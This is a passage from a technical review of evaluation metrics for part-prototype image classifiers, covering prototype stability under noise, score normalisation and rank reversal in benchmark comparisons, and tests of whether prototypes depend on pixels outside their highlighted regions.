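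*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes* tested cropped and rotated images. On the changed images, ProtoPNet detected different prototypes, including some from other classes, while ProtoTree took the same path through its decision tree. The path depends on whether each prototype along it is present, so moderate changes in the prototypes' scores may not affect it. It also doesn't depend on where a prototype matches the image, so a prototype could match the head in one version and the wing in the other without changing the path.

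Someone who can tamper with the network can do more damage. *Birds look like cars* (2025) manipulated ProtoViT, a part-prototype network, so that it explained bird species with prototypes of cars while still classifying 85% of the birds correctly. Strictly speaking, this is not a failure of continuity, because the manipulation changed the network rather than the photographs. But the paper also presents backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger in the input changes how the network behaves. A continuity score averaged over ordinary noise would almost certainly miss the trigger.

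### Does a prototype stay on the same part of the bird?

A peak that moves by one cell may still be on the beak, or it may have moved from the beak to the breast. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) therefore used the bird parts that people have marked in the CUB-200 pictures. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, they compute a stability score as follows:

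1. Enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph and find the highest point.
2. Draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around that point.
3. List which of the 15 annotated parts, such as the back, breast, eye or leg, lie inside the box.
4. Add noise to the photograph and repeat the first three steps. The prototype is stable on this picture if both lists are identical.

The calculation uses the test pictures of the prototype's own class. If the lists agree in 17 of 30 pictures, the prototype's stability is 56.7%. The network's score is the average over all its prototypes. The score depends only on the location of the peak, so it isn't affected by differences in the scales networks use for similarity.

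If the box moves by a few pixels and now includes the throat as well as the beak and eye, the lists differ and the prototype counts as unstable, although a user would hardly notice the change. But if the box contains no annotated part in either version, the two empty lists match, so a prototype that jumps from one patch of sky to another counts as stable.

Huang and colleagues used random noise for their main results. They also tried adversarial noise designed to disturb the similarity maps and got consistent results.

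Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) compare seven networks on this score in *OPAL*. They also report consistency, the share of prototypes that fall on the same part in at least 80% of the pictures of their class:

| Network | Stability (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 56.7 | 28.3 |
| ProtoPool | 58.4 | 35.7 |
| ProtoPShare | 58.8 | 9.9 |
| LucidPPN | 66.3 | 71.2 |
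| OPAL | 75.9 | 50.5 |
| PIP-Net | 89.7 | 49.8 |

OPAL, their own network, reserves five channels for each species and, like PIP-Net, applies a softmax across the channels in every cell. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and uses part masks from another model during training.

The networks do not all use the same backbone. The values for ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool match those that Huang and colleagues obtained with ResNet-152, whereas OPAL's main experiments use ConvNeXt-Tiny. The difference in backbones probably doesn't explain PIP-Net's lead, because ProtoPNet's stability ranged only from 53.8% to 60.4% across five backbones. Background prototypes may explain some of the lead, because PIP-Net's saliency maps highlight a lot of background, where matching empty lists are likely.

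ProtoTree has by far the lowest stability here, although it seemed more robust than ProtoPNet to crops and rotations. These findings are compatible because the crop test measured which prototypes the network found, while the stability score measures where it found them.

ProtoPShare shows that stability and consistency can differ widely. Its prototypes stay on the same parts under noise about as often as ProtoPNet's, but only one in ten falls on the same part across images. Stability under noise is therefore weak evidence that a prototype represents a particular part.

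Huang and colleagues attribute some of the instability to the backbone. Deep layers lose information about where things are in the image, so a cell may no longer describe the pixels beneath it. To counter this, they compute the cosine similarity of every pair of cells in a shallow layer and again in the deepest one, and penalise the network if the two values differ by more than 0.1. Adding this penalty to their own network raised its stability by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the backbone.

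They also report that more accurate networks tend to have higher stability. This is compatible with the loss of accuracy that Hoffmann and colleagues found, because that loss came from making a single design more robust, while Huang and colleagues compare different designs. The trend has exceptions. With the VGG-19 backbone, TesNet is 3 percentage points more accurate than ProtoPool but 4.5 points less stable.

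### Seven changes at once

Testing continuity requires no annotated parts, so Schlinge and colleagues can do it on all four of their datasets. They apply seven changes together to each picture. They raise the brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5% each, shift the hue by 0.05, add 5% noise, compress the picture at a JPEG quality of 90% and blur it with a 3 by 3 kernel.

They then measure how the five strongest prototypes and the class outputs respond:

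- peak shift = PLC, applied to one prototype's similarity maps before and after
- score change = |s − s′| / s, where s and s′ are its similarity scores before and after
- rank change = the number of places by which it moves in the ranking of all prototypes
- pattern change = PALC, also applied to the maps before and after
- output change = 1 − Σ min(o, o′) / Σ max(o, o′), where o and o′ are the outputs for each class before and after

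Another measure applies the formula for output change to the cells of the similarity map, and one more counts how many places the predicted class falls in the ranking.

Suppose a prototype's score falls from 6 to 5, which is a score change of 16.7%. Its peak moves down one row, so the peak shift is 1, and it drops from third to eighth place, so the rank change is 5. Suppose also that the outputs for three classes go from (10, 4, 2) to (9, 5, 2). The smaller values for each class add up to 15 and the larger ones to 17, so the output change is 1 − 15/17, or about 12%. The predicted class still has the highest output.

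The results for the bird pictures are:

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change | 16.9% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Peak shift (cells) | 1.20 | 2.64 | 0.05 |
| Output change | about 6% | about 6% | about 6% |

At most 5% of PIP-Net's prototype peaks moved, because the average shift is 0.05 cells and a peak that moves at all moves by at least one cell. ProtoPNet's average of 1.20 is harder to interpret. Nearly every peak may have moved to a neighbouring cell, or about a quarter of them may have jumped to random places while the rest did not move. The user would probably overlook the small shifts but not the jumps.

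The seven changes move ProtoPool's peaks 2.64 cells on average, almost four times the typical distance of 0.71 cells between the peaks of different prototypes in the same photograph. This is probably because the peaks move together, so a user would see five crops of one spot before the changes and five crops of a different spot afterwards.

This result conflicts with the stability scores from Huang and colleagues, who found ProtoPool slightly more stable than ProtoPNet on four of the five backbones they tried. Training may explain the difference. ProtoPool classified only 67% of the birds correctly in Schlinge and colleagues' study, compared with 78% to 82% in Huang and colleagues' study. The low continuity may therefore be due more to these particular trained models than to ProtoPool's design.

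ProtoPool's formula may also exaggerate its score change. It subtracts the mean of the similarity map from the maximum, which leaves a small score if the prototype responds almost everywhere. For example, if the maximum falls from 3.0 to 2.7 and the mean rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the maximum changes by 10%, but the score drops by 40%, from 1.0 to 0.6.

The models' stability ranking varies by dataset. On NICO and AwA2, ProtoPool is more stable than ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet is more sensitive on NICO than on the bird and car datasets, which Schlinge and colleagues take as a sign that it relies on simpler features when the task is easier. Applying the seven changes one at a time would test this. If a shift in hue alone caused most of the drop in a prototype's score, the prototype would probably depend on colour.

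### How the score formulas affect the comparison

Some of the gap between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet comes from how they calculate their scores. PIP-Net's softmax, unlike ProtoPNet's logarithm, is least sensitive to changes in very good matches.

Suppose two channels compete for a cell and the first leads by 8 in raw value, which gives it a share of 0.9997. If noise cuts the lead to 6, the share falls by 0.2%, to 0.9975. But if the first channel leads by only 1 and the same amount of noise puts it 1 behind, its share falls by 63%, from 0.73 to 0.27. Schlinge and colleagues follow only the five strongest prototypes, which are the most likely to have a large lead.

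Small changes in score can still alter what the user sees. If the strongest channels have scores of 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996, a change of 0.3% is enough to reverse their order, and a channel from sixth place may enter the top five. Schlinge and colleagues find that PIP-Net's ranks fluctuate more than its scores, and they suspect that its top scores are very close together. If a user sees five crops, counting how many stay the same would measure the change more directly. This count would also be easier to compare between networks than rank change, which depends on the number of prototypes.

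### Stable prototypes, moving outputs

PIP-Net's scores are roughly 30 times as stable as ProtoPNet's, yet both models' outputs change by about 6%. Schlinge and colleagues explain that the classification layer sometimes amplifies small differences between scores, but it can't amplify them enough to account for this. PIP-Net's weights are never negative, so if every score changed by 0.5%, the weighted sum u for a class would change by at most 0.5%. The network then computes log(u² + 1), which at most doubles a small relative change, so the outputs would change by at most about 1%, not 6%.

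Most of the change therefore probably comes from prototypes outside the top five. About 60 others are active in a bird picture, and many of them may have only a narrow lead in their cell, or none, so their shares can change a lot.

These weaker prototypes may mostly affect species that were unlikely to be predicted anyway. The formula adds up the outputs for all 200 species. Suppose the predicted species' output stays at 10 while the other 199 outputs together fall from 10 to 8.8. The output change is then 6%, all of it from species that were not predicted. This fits Schlinge and colleagues' observation that PIP-Net's predicted class stays relatively stable.

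ProtoPool shows the opposite pattern: its scores change by half, while its outputs change by 6%. Its five strongest prototypes are a small part of the roughly 168 active in a bird picture, so the others can dilute their effect. Changes can also cancel out. If one score rises by 10% and another falls by 10%, the average score change is 10%, but a class that uses both equally may keep the same total.

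The output changes are not strictly comparable across the three networks. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool have some negative class weights, so their outputs can be negative, which can distort the percentage change. If two outputs go from (10, −4) to (9, −5), the output change is 33%. Adding 100 to all four values lowers it to 1%, although the class probabilities stay the same. The similar figures of about 6% therefore do not show that the three networks are equally robust.

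### Training on the test

PIP-Net learns its prototypes from paired views that differ in brightness, contrast, hue and sharpness, so its training included changes similar to four of the seven in the test.

Schlinge and colleagues reduced this advantage by training all three networks on pictures with altered colours and lighting, which the original versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool did not use. But these two networks only had to classify the altered pictures correctly and could use different prototypes each time, whereas PIP-Net's alignment loss penalises switching prototypes.

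One reply is that training for stability is a legitimate way to get it. The test uses photographs the network has not seen, so PIP-Net must have learned something that carries over to new birds. Nauta and Seifert recommend training on any variation likely to occur in use. They also argue that the choice of alterations indirectly encodes human judgement, since people choose changes that leave a beak looking like a beak.

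PIP-Net's stability also seems to extend to changes it was not trained on. In the comparison by Carretero and colleagues, it scored 89.7% under random noise, which is not among the alterations its inventors list. Carretero and colleagues suggest that its training on unlabelled pictures and its additional losses may explain the high score.

The architecture seems to matter too. Their own network, OPAL, has a stability of 75.9% without an alignment loss. When they replaced the maximum with an average and removed the softmax, stability fell to 65.1% and consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3%, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The softmax and the maximum thus account for about 11 points of OPAL's stability, and PIP-Net has both. Researchers could measure how much the alignment loss adds by training PIP-Net without it or by adding a similar loss to ProtoPNet.

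Schlinge and colleagues also conclude that PIP-Net's training helps it extract high-level features that represent parts of an object. Stability does not establish this, because a channel that detects any diagonal edge could also remain stable under a little blur and a change in brightness. PIP-Net's consistency of 49.8% suggests that about half of its prototypes do not reliably fall on one annotated part, even though nearly all of them stay in place under noise.

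### When an explanation should change

Researchers usually measure contrastivity as well as continuity to guard against explanations that never change. But the 49 imaginary channels that each respond at a fixed cell would score well on both, and only their useless classifications would reveal the problem.

Moving the bird would expose fixed channels without class labels. If we shift the photograph 32 pixels to the right, a prototype for the beak should respond one cell further to the right, while a fixed channel would still respond in the same place. Under crops, shifts and rotations, a good explanation moves with the object, so a peak shift of 0 would be a failure.

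The averages may also include pictures in which the model's decision changed, and these can strongly affect them. Suppose noise changes the predicted species in 10% of the pictures, and the scores of the top five change by 80% in those pictures and by 5% in the rest. The average score change is then 12.5%, and more than half of it comes from pictures in which a change in the explanation was justified. Reporting the two groups separately would solve this problem.

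The pictures whose prediction changes should be tested separately, because for them a very stable explanation would be a bad sign. Suppose PIP-Net scores a picture 10.0 for summer tanager and 9.8 for cardinal, and noise in the weaker prototypes raises the cardinal score to 10.1. The prediction changes to cardinal, but the five crops shown to the user may be the same as before, with almost the same scores. Continuity would be nearly perfect, yet the user couldn't tell why the prediction changed.

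## How does normalising scores across models change the comparison?

The measures of contrastivity and continuity have different units: peak shifts are in cells, score changes in per cent, rank changes in places and prototype distances in cosine units. Some are better when high and others when low. Researchers have to rescale them, usually to values between 0 and 1, before drawing them on one chart or averaging them, and the choice of scale can decide which model looks better.

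### Four ways to rescale a score

If higher is better, researchers can rescale a model's value x in several ways:

- fixed bounds = (x − lowest possible value) / (highest possible value − lowest possible value)
- division by the maximum = x / highest value among the compared models
- min-max = (x − lowest value among the models) / (highest value among them − lowest value among them)
- reference level = x / the value that chance or some other known case would give

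Here are the results for the distance between the peaks of different prototypes on the bird pictures:

| Scale | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value (cells) | 1.95 | 0.71 | 3.99 |
| Fixed bounds, 0 to 12 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Division by the maximum | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Min-max | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of random placement (4.57) | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

The order is the same in every row, but PIP-Net looks perfect on two of the scales and poor on another. Even the fixed bounds are debatable, because 12 cells is the largest possible distance between two peaks, and five peaks can't all be that far apart. Their average distance is at most 7.2 cells, reached when two peaks are in one corner and three are in the opposite corner. Using that bound raises PIP-Net's value from 0.33 to 0.55.

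Min-max scaling sets the lowest model's score to 0 and the highest to 1, however small the gap between them. On NICO, ProtoPool, ProtoPNet and PIP-Net have accuracies of 89.89%, 90.04% and 91.40%, which become 0, 0.10 and 1 after scaling.

If lower is better, researchers also have to invert the scale, which they can do in several ways. The average score changes on the bird pictures are 0.5% for PIP-Net, 16.9% for ProtoPNet and 49.3% for ProtoPool. Dividing each value by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.99, 0.66 and 0, which puts ProtoPNet closer to PIP-Net than to ProtoPool. Dividing the best value by each model's value instead gives 1, 0.03 and 0.01, so ProtoPNet is almost level with ProtoPool.

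Designers of composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one index, face the same choices. The United Nations originally scaled each statistic in its Human Development Index between the lowest and highest values observed among countries, so a country's index could fall just because another country had improved. In 1994 the UN switched to fixed limits.

### What the published charts leave open

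In the journal version of their comparison, Schlinge and colleagues normalise the contrastivity and continuity results by "either fixed metric boundaries or the maximum values observed across models". They invert the axes on which lower is better, so that better models cover a larger area of the chart. They don't say in the text which normalisation they used for each axis, how they inverted the axes, or whether each dataset has its own maximum.

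We used the raw tables in the first preprint to calculate how much this matters. The calculations below are ours, not Schlinge and colleagues'.

The prototype distance between classes is 0.01 for ProtoPNet and 0.00 for ProtoPool, and PIP-Net has no value. Dividing by the highest score among the models gives ProtoPNet a 1 for a distance that is nearly zero. With the fixed bounds of cosine distance, 0 and 2, it gets 0.005. Division is also less reliable because the scores are rounded. The 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and the 0.00 anything below 0.005, so ProtoPool's normalised value could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1. Schlinge and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's distances as low, which suggests they used fixed bounds on this axis.

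A model's normalised score change can depend heavily on which other models are in the comparison. When score changes are divided by the maximum and inverted, ProtoPNet's value is 0.66. Without ProtoPool, ProtoPNet would have the largest score change, and its value would drop to about 0 even though its raw score change would be the same.

A model can also seem to get worse from one dataset to the next because its competitors get better. PIP-Net's activation entropy is 0.34 on the bird pictures and 0.35 on NICO, while the highest entropy among the models is 0.99 on the birds but only 0.75 on NICO. Normalising by each dataset's own maximum would lower PIP-Net's inverted value from 0.66 to 0.53, although its entropy hardly changes.

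Schlinge and colleagues draw some of their conclusions by comparing one axis with another. For example, they find that ProtoPool's peaks shift a lot compared with its broader activation patterns, and infer that the patterns are relatively stable. But the two measures have different units. On the bird pictures, ProtoPool's average peak shift of 2.64 cells is the largest of the three models, so dividing each model's shift by the largest of the three would put ProtoPool at the worst end of the axis. Yet 2.64 cells is only 22% of the largest possible shift, which is 12 cells. Pattern change has a natural limit of 100%, so it may well have been scaled differently. Their conclusion that PIP-Net's ranks fluctuate more than its scores has the same problem, because it compares rank positions with percentages.

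### When the order itself reverses

Normalising by the number of prototypes reverses which model looks more stable. Under noise and the other alterations, ProtoPNet's five strongest prototypes move by an average of 10.88 places in the ranking, and ProtoPool's by 2.38. But ProtoPNet ranks 2,000 prototypes and ProtoPool only 205, so the shift is 0.54% of all prototypes for ProtoPNet and 1.16% for ProtoPool. Counting only the prototypes active in a typical picture (about 1,348 and 168) gives 0.81% and 1.41%, so ProtoPNet still looks more stable.

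There are reasons to use either the normalised or the raw score. Near-duplicate prototypes with almost equal scores can easily change places, and a network with 2,000 prototypes has more room for such changes. Dividing by the number of prototypes accounts for this. But if a user sees only the top five crops, a prototype that drops from third to fourteenth place disappears from the explanation, whether the network has 200 prototypes or 2,000.

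For PIP-Net, even the number of prototypes depends on which channels are counted. Schlinge and colleagues report that on the bird pictures, only about 858 of its 2,048 channels have any weight in the classification, and about 68 are active in a typical picture. Dividing the same rank change by 68 instead of 2,048 gives a result about 30 times larger.

Applying the same increasing function to every model's score on a metric does not change the order of the models. If lower scores are better, inverting them so that higher is better still ranks the same model first. Dividing by the number of prototypes can change the order because it uses a different divisor for each model.

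*Normalized AOPC* (2024) found the same effect in a test of faithfulness for text classifiers. The test removes the words that an explanation ranks as important and measures how the model's output changes. The lowest and highest scores an explanation can reach differ between models and between inputs. Rescaling by these limits substantially changed the ranking of the models but largely preserved the ranking of explanation methods within each model, since those methods share the same limits.

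### Averages and the effect of a new competitor

Suppose we want one continuity score that combines score change and rank change. We can invert and average the two in the following ways:

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|
| Score change | 16.9% | 49.3% |
| Rank change (places) | 10.88 | 2.38 |
| Average after division by the maximum | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Average with fixed bounds | 0.91 | 0.75 |

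When scores are divided by the maximum across models, ProtoPNet gets 0.66 for score change and 0 for rank change, while ProtoPool gets 0 and 0.78. When score change is instead divided by 100% and rank change by the number of prototypes, ProtoPNet gets 0.83 and 0.99, and ProtoPool gets 0.51 and 0.99. ProtoPool therefore scores higher overall with the first method, and ProtoPNet with the second. The 100% bound is a convention, since a score can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by more, such as by 150% from 2 to 5.

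The order reverses because the two scales weight the metrics differently. When we divide by the maximum, one place in the ranking counts as much as 4.5 percentage points of score change (49.3/10.88). With fixed bounds, one place counts as much as 0.05 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 0.49 for ProtoPool. Averaging the metrics equally does not make them equally important, because the divisors have already weighted them.

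When scores are divided by the maximum, adding a network can change how much one metric counts relative to the other. Suppose we add a fourth network with a score change of 30% and a rank change of 20 places, worse than ProtoPNet on both. The largest rank change is now 20, so ProtoPNet's value on that metric rises from 0 to 0.46 and ProtoPool's from 0.78 to 0.88. The averages become 0.56 for ProtoPNet and 0.44 for ProtoPool, so ProtoPNet now ranks above ProtoPool only because a worse network was added. A rank change of 13 places for the fourth network would have been enough to reverse their order.

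Decision theorists call this rank reversal. In 1983, Belton and Gear showed that it could happen in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method for weighing options by several criteria. Adding a copy of one option changed which of the original options came first. The method scaled the options' values on each criterion to add up to 1, so adding the copy lowered the scaled values of all the original options. Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the largest value instead. This prevents reversals caused by copies, which can't set a new maximum, but not those caused by an option like the fourth network.

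Averaging ranks instead of scores does not solve the problem. If we compare only ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, each comes first on one of the two metrics, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. If we add the fourth network, it ranks between them on score change and last on rank change, so ProtoPNet stays at 1.5 but ProtoPool drops to 2. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt treated multi-task machine-learning benchmarks as elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They applied Arrow's theorem, which implies that no reasonable way of combining rankings can always keep the order of two candidates independent of a third.

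The choice of metrics also affects the comparison. If we add peak shift to the average, again divided by the maximum, ProtoPNet gets 0.55 for it and ProtoPool gets 0. ProtoPNet then averages 0.40 over the three metrics and ProtoPool 0.26, so ProtoPNet leads even without the fourth network.

If one model beats another on every metric and both are scaled the same way, averaging can't reverse their order. On the bird pictures, PIP-Net beats both other models on location contrast, entropy, score change and peak shift, so its lead on these four metrics doesn't depend on how we weight them. The order of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool could change much more easily.

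### The area of a radar chart

A radar chart has one axis for each metric, all starting from the same centre. Lines join a model's values on neighbouring axes to form a polygon. For n axes at equal angles and values r₁ to rₙ, the area is

½ · sin(2π/n) · (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁).

Each term multiplies the values on two neighbouring axes, so the area depends on the order of the axes. Suppose one model has values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four axes, and another has 0.5 on all of them. Both polygons have an area of 0.5. If we reorder the axes so that the first model's values are 1, 0, 1 and 0, its area drops to 0, while the second model's area stays the same.

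The area also exaggerates differences. A model with 0.5 on every axis covers a quarter of the chart, although its average is half the maximum. A model that scores above zero on only one axis has no area. Dividing score change, rank change and peak shift by their maxima gives ProtoPool the values 0, 0.78 and 0, so its polygon is a line.

Areas are also hard to compare for PIP-Net because it has no values for the prototype distances, which are two of the seven contrastivity metrics. If a chart drew the missing values as zeros, PIP-Net would lose four of its seven triangles with the axes in the order in which Schlinge and colleagues list the metrics, but only three if the two axes were next to each other. Leaving the two axes out for PIP-Net avoids this loss, but its polygon then has fewer axes than the others, so the areas are no longer comparable.

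### ProtoScore: the same formula for every model

ProtoScore, the benchmark for networks whose prototypes are whole examples, averages nine scores with equal weights, without rescaling them by the best competitor. Monke and colleagues, who define the scores, say that each runs from 0 to 1. A distance d that should be small becomes exp(−d), which is 1 when d is 0 and approaches 0 as d grows.

| Score | Calculation |
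|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of inputs that get the same prediction as their prototype |
| Consistency | exp(−average distance between corresponding prototypes from different training runs) |
| Continuity | exp(−average distance between the nearest prototypes before and after noise) |
| Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | Silhouette score of the prototypes |
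| Compactness | exp(−0.08 · (M − 1)) for M prototypes |
| Confidence | exp(−average distance from an input to its nearest prototype) |
| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype near their centre |
| Cohesion of latent space | Silhouette score of the clusters |

The silhouette score measures how much closer a point lies to its own cluster than to the nearest other one.

Adding a competitor can't change any of these scores, so ProtoScore avoids that kind of rank reversal. But its scales are less uniform than they look. Silhouette scores can be as low as −1, and the published formula for contrastivity has no upper limit. With its constant of 0.08, the compactness score is about 0.5 for ten prototypes, which suits the networks that Monke and colleagues tested. The score would be less than one in ten million for ProtoPool's 205 bird prototypes and smaller still for ProtoPNet's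 2,000, so both would appear as zero on a chart.

The distances also depend on the scale of the embedding space. Suppose the encoder doubled all distances, and the classifier and decoder compensated so that every prediction stayed the same. For the benchmark's first heartbeat model, contrastivity would rise from 0.43 to 0.86, while consistency would fall from 0.28 to 0.08 and confidence from 0.67 to 0.45. The total would stay at 0.65 because the changes happen to cancel out.

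Monke and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two prototype methods, MAP (Model-Agnostic Prototype) and MSP (Model-Specific Prototype), on the heartbeat recordings, with five models each. Total scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.68 for MAP and from 0.56 to 0.64 for MSP. They conclude that MAP is more effective at optimising prototype quality, although MSP does better on some individual scores.

MAP's lead comes entirely from input completeness. Its five models score between 0.57 and 0.80 on this measure, while four of the five MSP models score 0 and the other scores 0.20. Both methods average 0.66 across the other eight scores. Input completeness also tends to favour MAP because MAP finds its prototypes with k-means clustering, and ProtoScore uses k-means to find the cluster centres that the prototypes should be near.

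A user who needs prototypes to represent the whole dataset may still be right to prefer MAP, since MSP's prototypes lie far from the cluster centres. For that user, input completeness should count for more than a ninth of the total, while for a user who mainly needs correct explanations, it may need to count for less. Monke and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a weakness in a property that matters for the application, and they suggest letting users set the weights in future.

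The methods also use embedding spaces of different sizes, with 20 dimensions for MAP and 4 for MSP on the heartbeat recordings. Distances tend to be larger in spaces with more dimensions, so the four scores based on distances to or between prototypes may not mean the same thing for both methods.

### What to print beside a normalised score

Monke and colleagues print all nine scores next to the total, so readers can check the arithmetic, which they couldn't do from a chart of totals. For one MAP model trained on simulated sensor signals, the printed total is 0.78, but the nine scores average 0.75. For one MSP model trained on engine noise, the printed total is 0.39, but the average is 0.48.

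Researchers should also report the spread between training runs, including that of the model that supplies the maximum, because it can change the other models' scores. On NICO, Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net uses 214 ± 137 prototypes, while ProtoPNet uses exactly 50 in every run. If we divided ProtoPNet's count by PIP-Net's average and subtracted the result from 1, ProtoPNet would get 0.77 for compactness. It would get 0.35 if PIP-Net's count were one standard deviation lower, and 0.86 if it were one standard deviation higher.

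Interpreting a value requires knowing the procedure as well as the formula. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) examines metrics for image segmentation, which compare a predicted region with the correct one. It shows that changing one step of the procedure can change the ranking of predictions even when the formula stays the same, and recommends reporting formulas, procedures and values together. For prototypes, the relevant details include the number of prototypes in the ranking, the base of the logarithm and the treatment of pictures whose predicted class changes.

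A chance or reference level helps readers judge whether a value is large. For score change, researchers could replace each photograph with a random one from the test set and measure how much the scores of the original top five change. Suppose noise changes a network's scores by 17%. That effect is fairly small if swapping the photograph changes them by 90%, but if swapping changes them by only 20%, the noise has almost as much effect as showing the network a different bird.

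For three of the contrastivity metrics on the bird pictures, a table with this information could look like this:

| | Distance between peaks (cells) | Pattern difference (%) | Activation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 39.83 ± 2.08 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| ProtoPool | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 15.60 ± 2.51 | 0.91 ± 0.01 |
| PIP-Net | 3.99 ± 0.06 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Possible range | 0 to 7.2 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 1 (base 10) or 2.30 (base e) |
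| Reference level | 4.57 for random cells | 98 for single random cells | 0.014 (base 10) for a perfect detector of one species |

Readers can chart a table of raw scores with whatever bounds suit their question, but they need the divisor for each axis to recover those scores from a normalised chart.

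## Do good scores mean that the explanation is faithful and the parts meaningful?

If a network does well on every measure so far, its prototypes respond in different places, their scores separate the species clearly, and noise hardly moves them. A user still can't tell from these results whether the pixels in the crops produced the scores, or whether each prototype stands for a part that a person would recognise.

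### How much of the photograph can one cell depend on?

A cell of the 7 by 7 feature map lies over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its vector can depend on many more pixels. A 3 by 3 convolution combines each position with its direct neighbours, so a cell depends on a square 3 pixels wide after one layer and 5 after two. Each time the network halves the resolution, later layers reach twice as far. The pixels that can affect a cell form its receptive field. In a standard ResNet-50, this field is more than 400 pixels wide by the last layer, while the photograph is 224 pixels wide.

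*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) examined the receptive fields of published part-prototype networks. With most backbones, every feature-map cell that the network compares with its prototypes can depend on every pixel. VGG-19 had the smallest average receptive field, at about 70% of the image. Two prototypes that respond in opposite corners of the feature map could therefore both depend on the bird's head and still score as far apart on location contrast.

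The receptive field is only an upper limit, since pixels near its edge may have almost no influence. Researchers have to change distant pixels to find out how much they matter.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, did this for bird pictures. Spatial misalignment means that a prototype's response depends on pixels outside the region shown to the user. Their test has three steps:

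1. Find the prototype with the highest score and draw the smallest box that contains the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map.
2. Search for a change to the pixels outside the box that lowers the prototype's score as far as possible, in 40 small steps that follow the network's gradient.
3. Run the network on the changed picture and compare the results.

If the box contained everything the prototype responded to, its score would stay the same. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the results were:

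| Network | Change of box | Drop in score | Rivals gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The change of box is one minus the intersection over union of the boxes before and after. The rivals are prototypes of other classes that score higher than the original prototype. The score of ProtoPNet's best prototype fell by almost a quarter, although every pixel inside the box stayed the same.

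A deliberate search finds changes that no camera would produce, so 23.7% is a poor estimate of the error in everyday use. But the main finding still holds, because if the box had contained all the relevant pixels, no change outside it, even a deliberate one, would have affected the score.

The size of the receptive field seems to matter. When Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG-16 backbone, which has a narrower field, the score dropped by only 7.0%.

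Training can also reduce the problem. In about half of the training pictures, Sacha and colleagues covered one to six random rectangles with grey or noise. This alone cut ProtoPNet's drop from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. They then added a second pass in which the network receives only the highlighted region, with a penalty if the similarity map differs from the one in the first pass. With both methods, the drop was 1.7% and the accuracy was 76.5%. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%.

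The gains vary between networks and datasets. ProtoPool's drop shrank only from 11.2% to 8.4%. On the car pictures, random rectangles alone did not reduce ProtoPNet's drop, but both methods together reduced it from 28.4% to 1.3%.

### Networks that see less at a time

Carmichael and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their network, PixPNet, cuts off the backbone at an earlier layer, where each cell has a smaller receptive field. It also replaces interpolation with a method that assigns each cell's similarity to its whole receptive field and keeps the highest value where fields overlap.

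| PixPNet backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, shortened | 9.7% of the image | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, shortened | 100% | 81.8% |

In the first version, pixels outside a small region cannot affect a match, so users don't have to rely on a test with noise. This version is about six percentage points less accurate than the ResNeXt version. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts, but this can't be true of the ResNeXt version, because its cells can depend on the whole image.

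They also compared ways of drawing the heat map. They started from an image of random pixels, put the original pixels back in the order in which the heat map ranked them, and tracked the prototype's score. The better the heat map, the sooner the score recovers. These are the shares of pixels needed for full recovery in two shortened networks:

| Heat map | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive fields | 4.1% | 72.8% |
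| Relevance propagation | 25.4% | 100% |
| Interpolation | 96.8% | 97.8% |

Schlinge and colleagues use relevance propagation for their saliency maps. On the ResNet-50 version, it did no better than interpolation, although it takes the network's weights into account. The test used images made mostly of random pixels, which are unlike any photograph, so the result may not carry over fully to normal pictures.

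### Noise outside the highlighted region

Schlinge and colleagues ran a milder version of the test by Sacha and colleagues. They drew a box around the top 5% of pixels in a prototype's saliency map, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside the box, and measured what changed. The results for the five strongest prototypes in each bird picture are:

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
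|---|---|---|---|
| Change of highlighted box | 42.8% | 44.9% | 43.5% |
| Pattern change in the feature map | 46.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| Peak shift (cells) | 0.24 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Score change | 3.7% | 44.0% | 0.03% |

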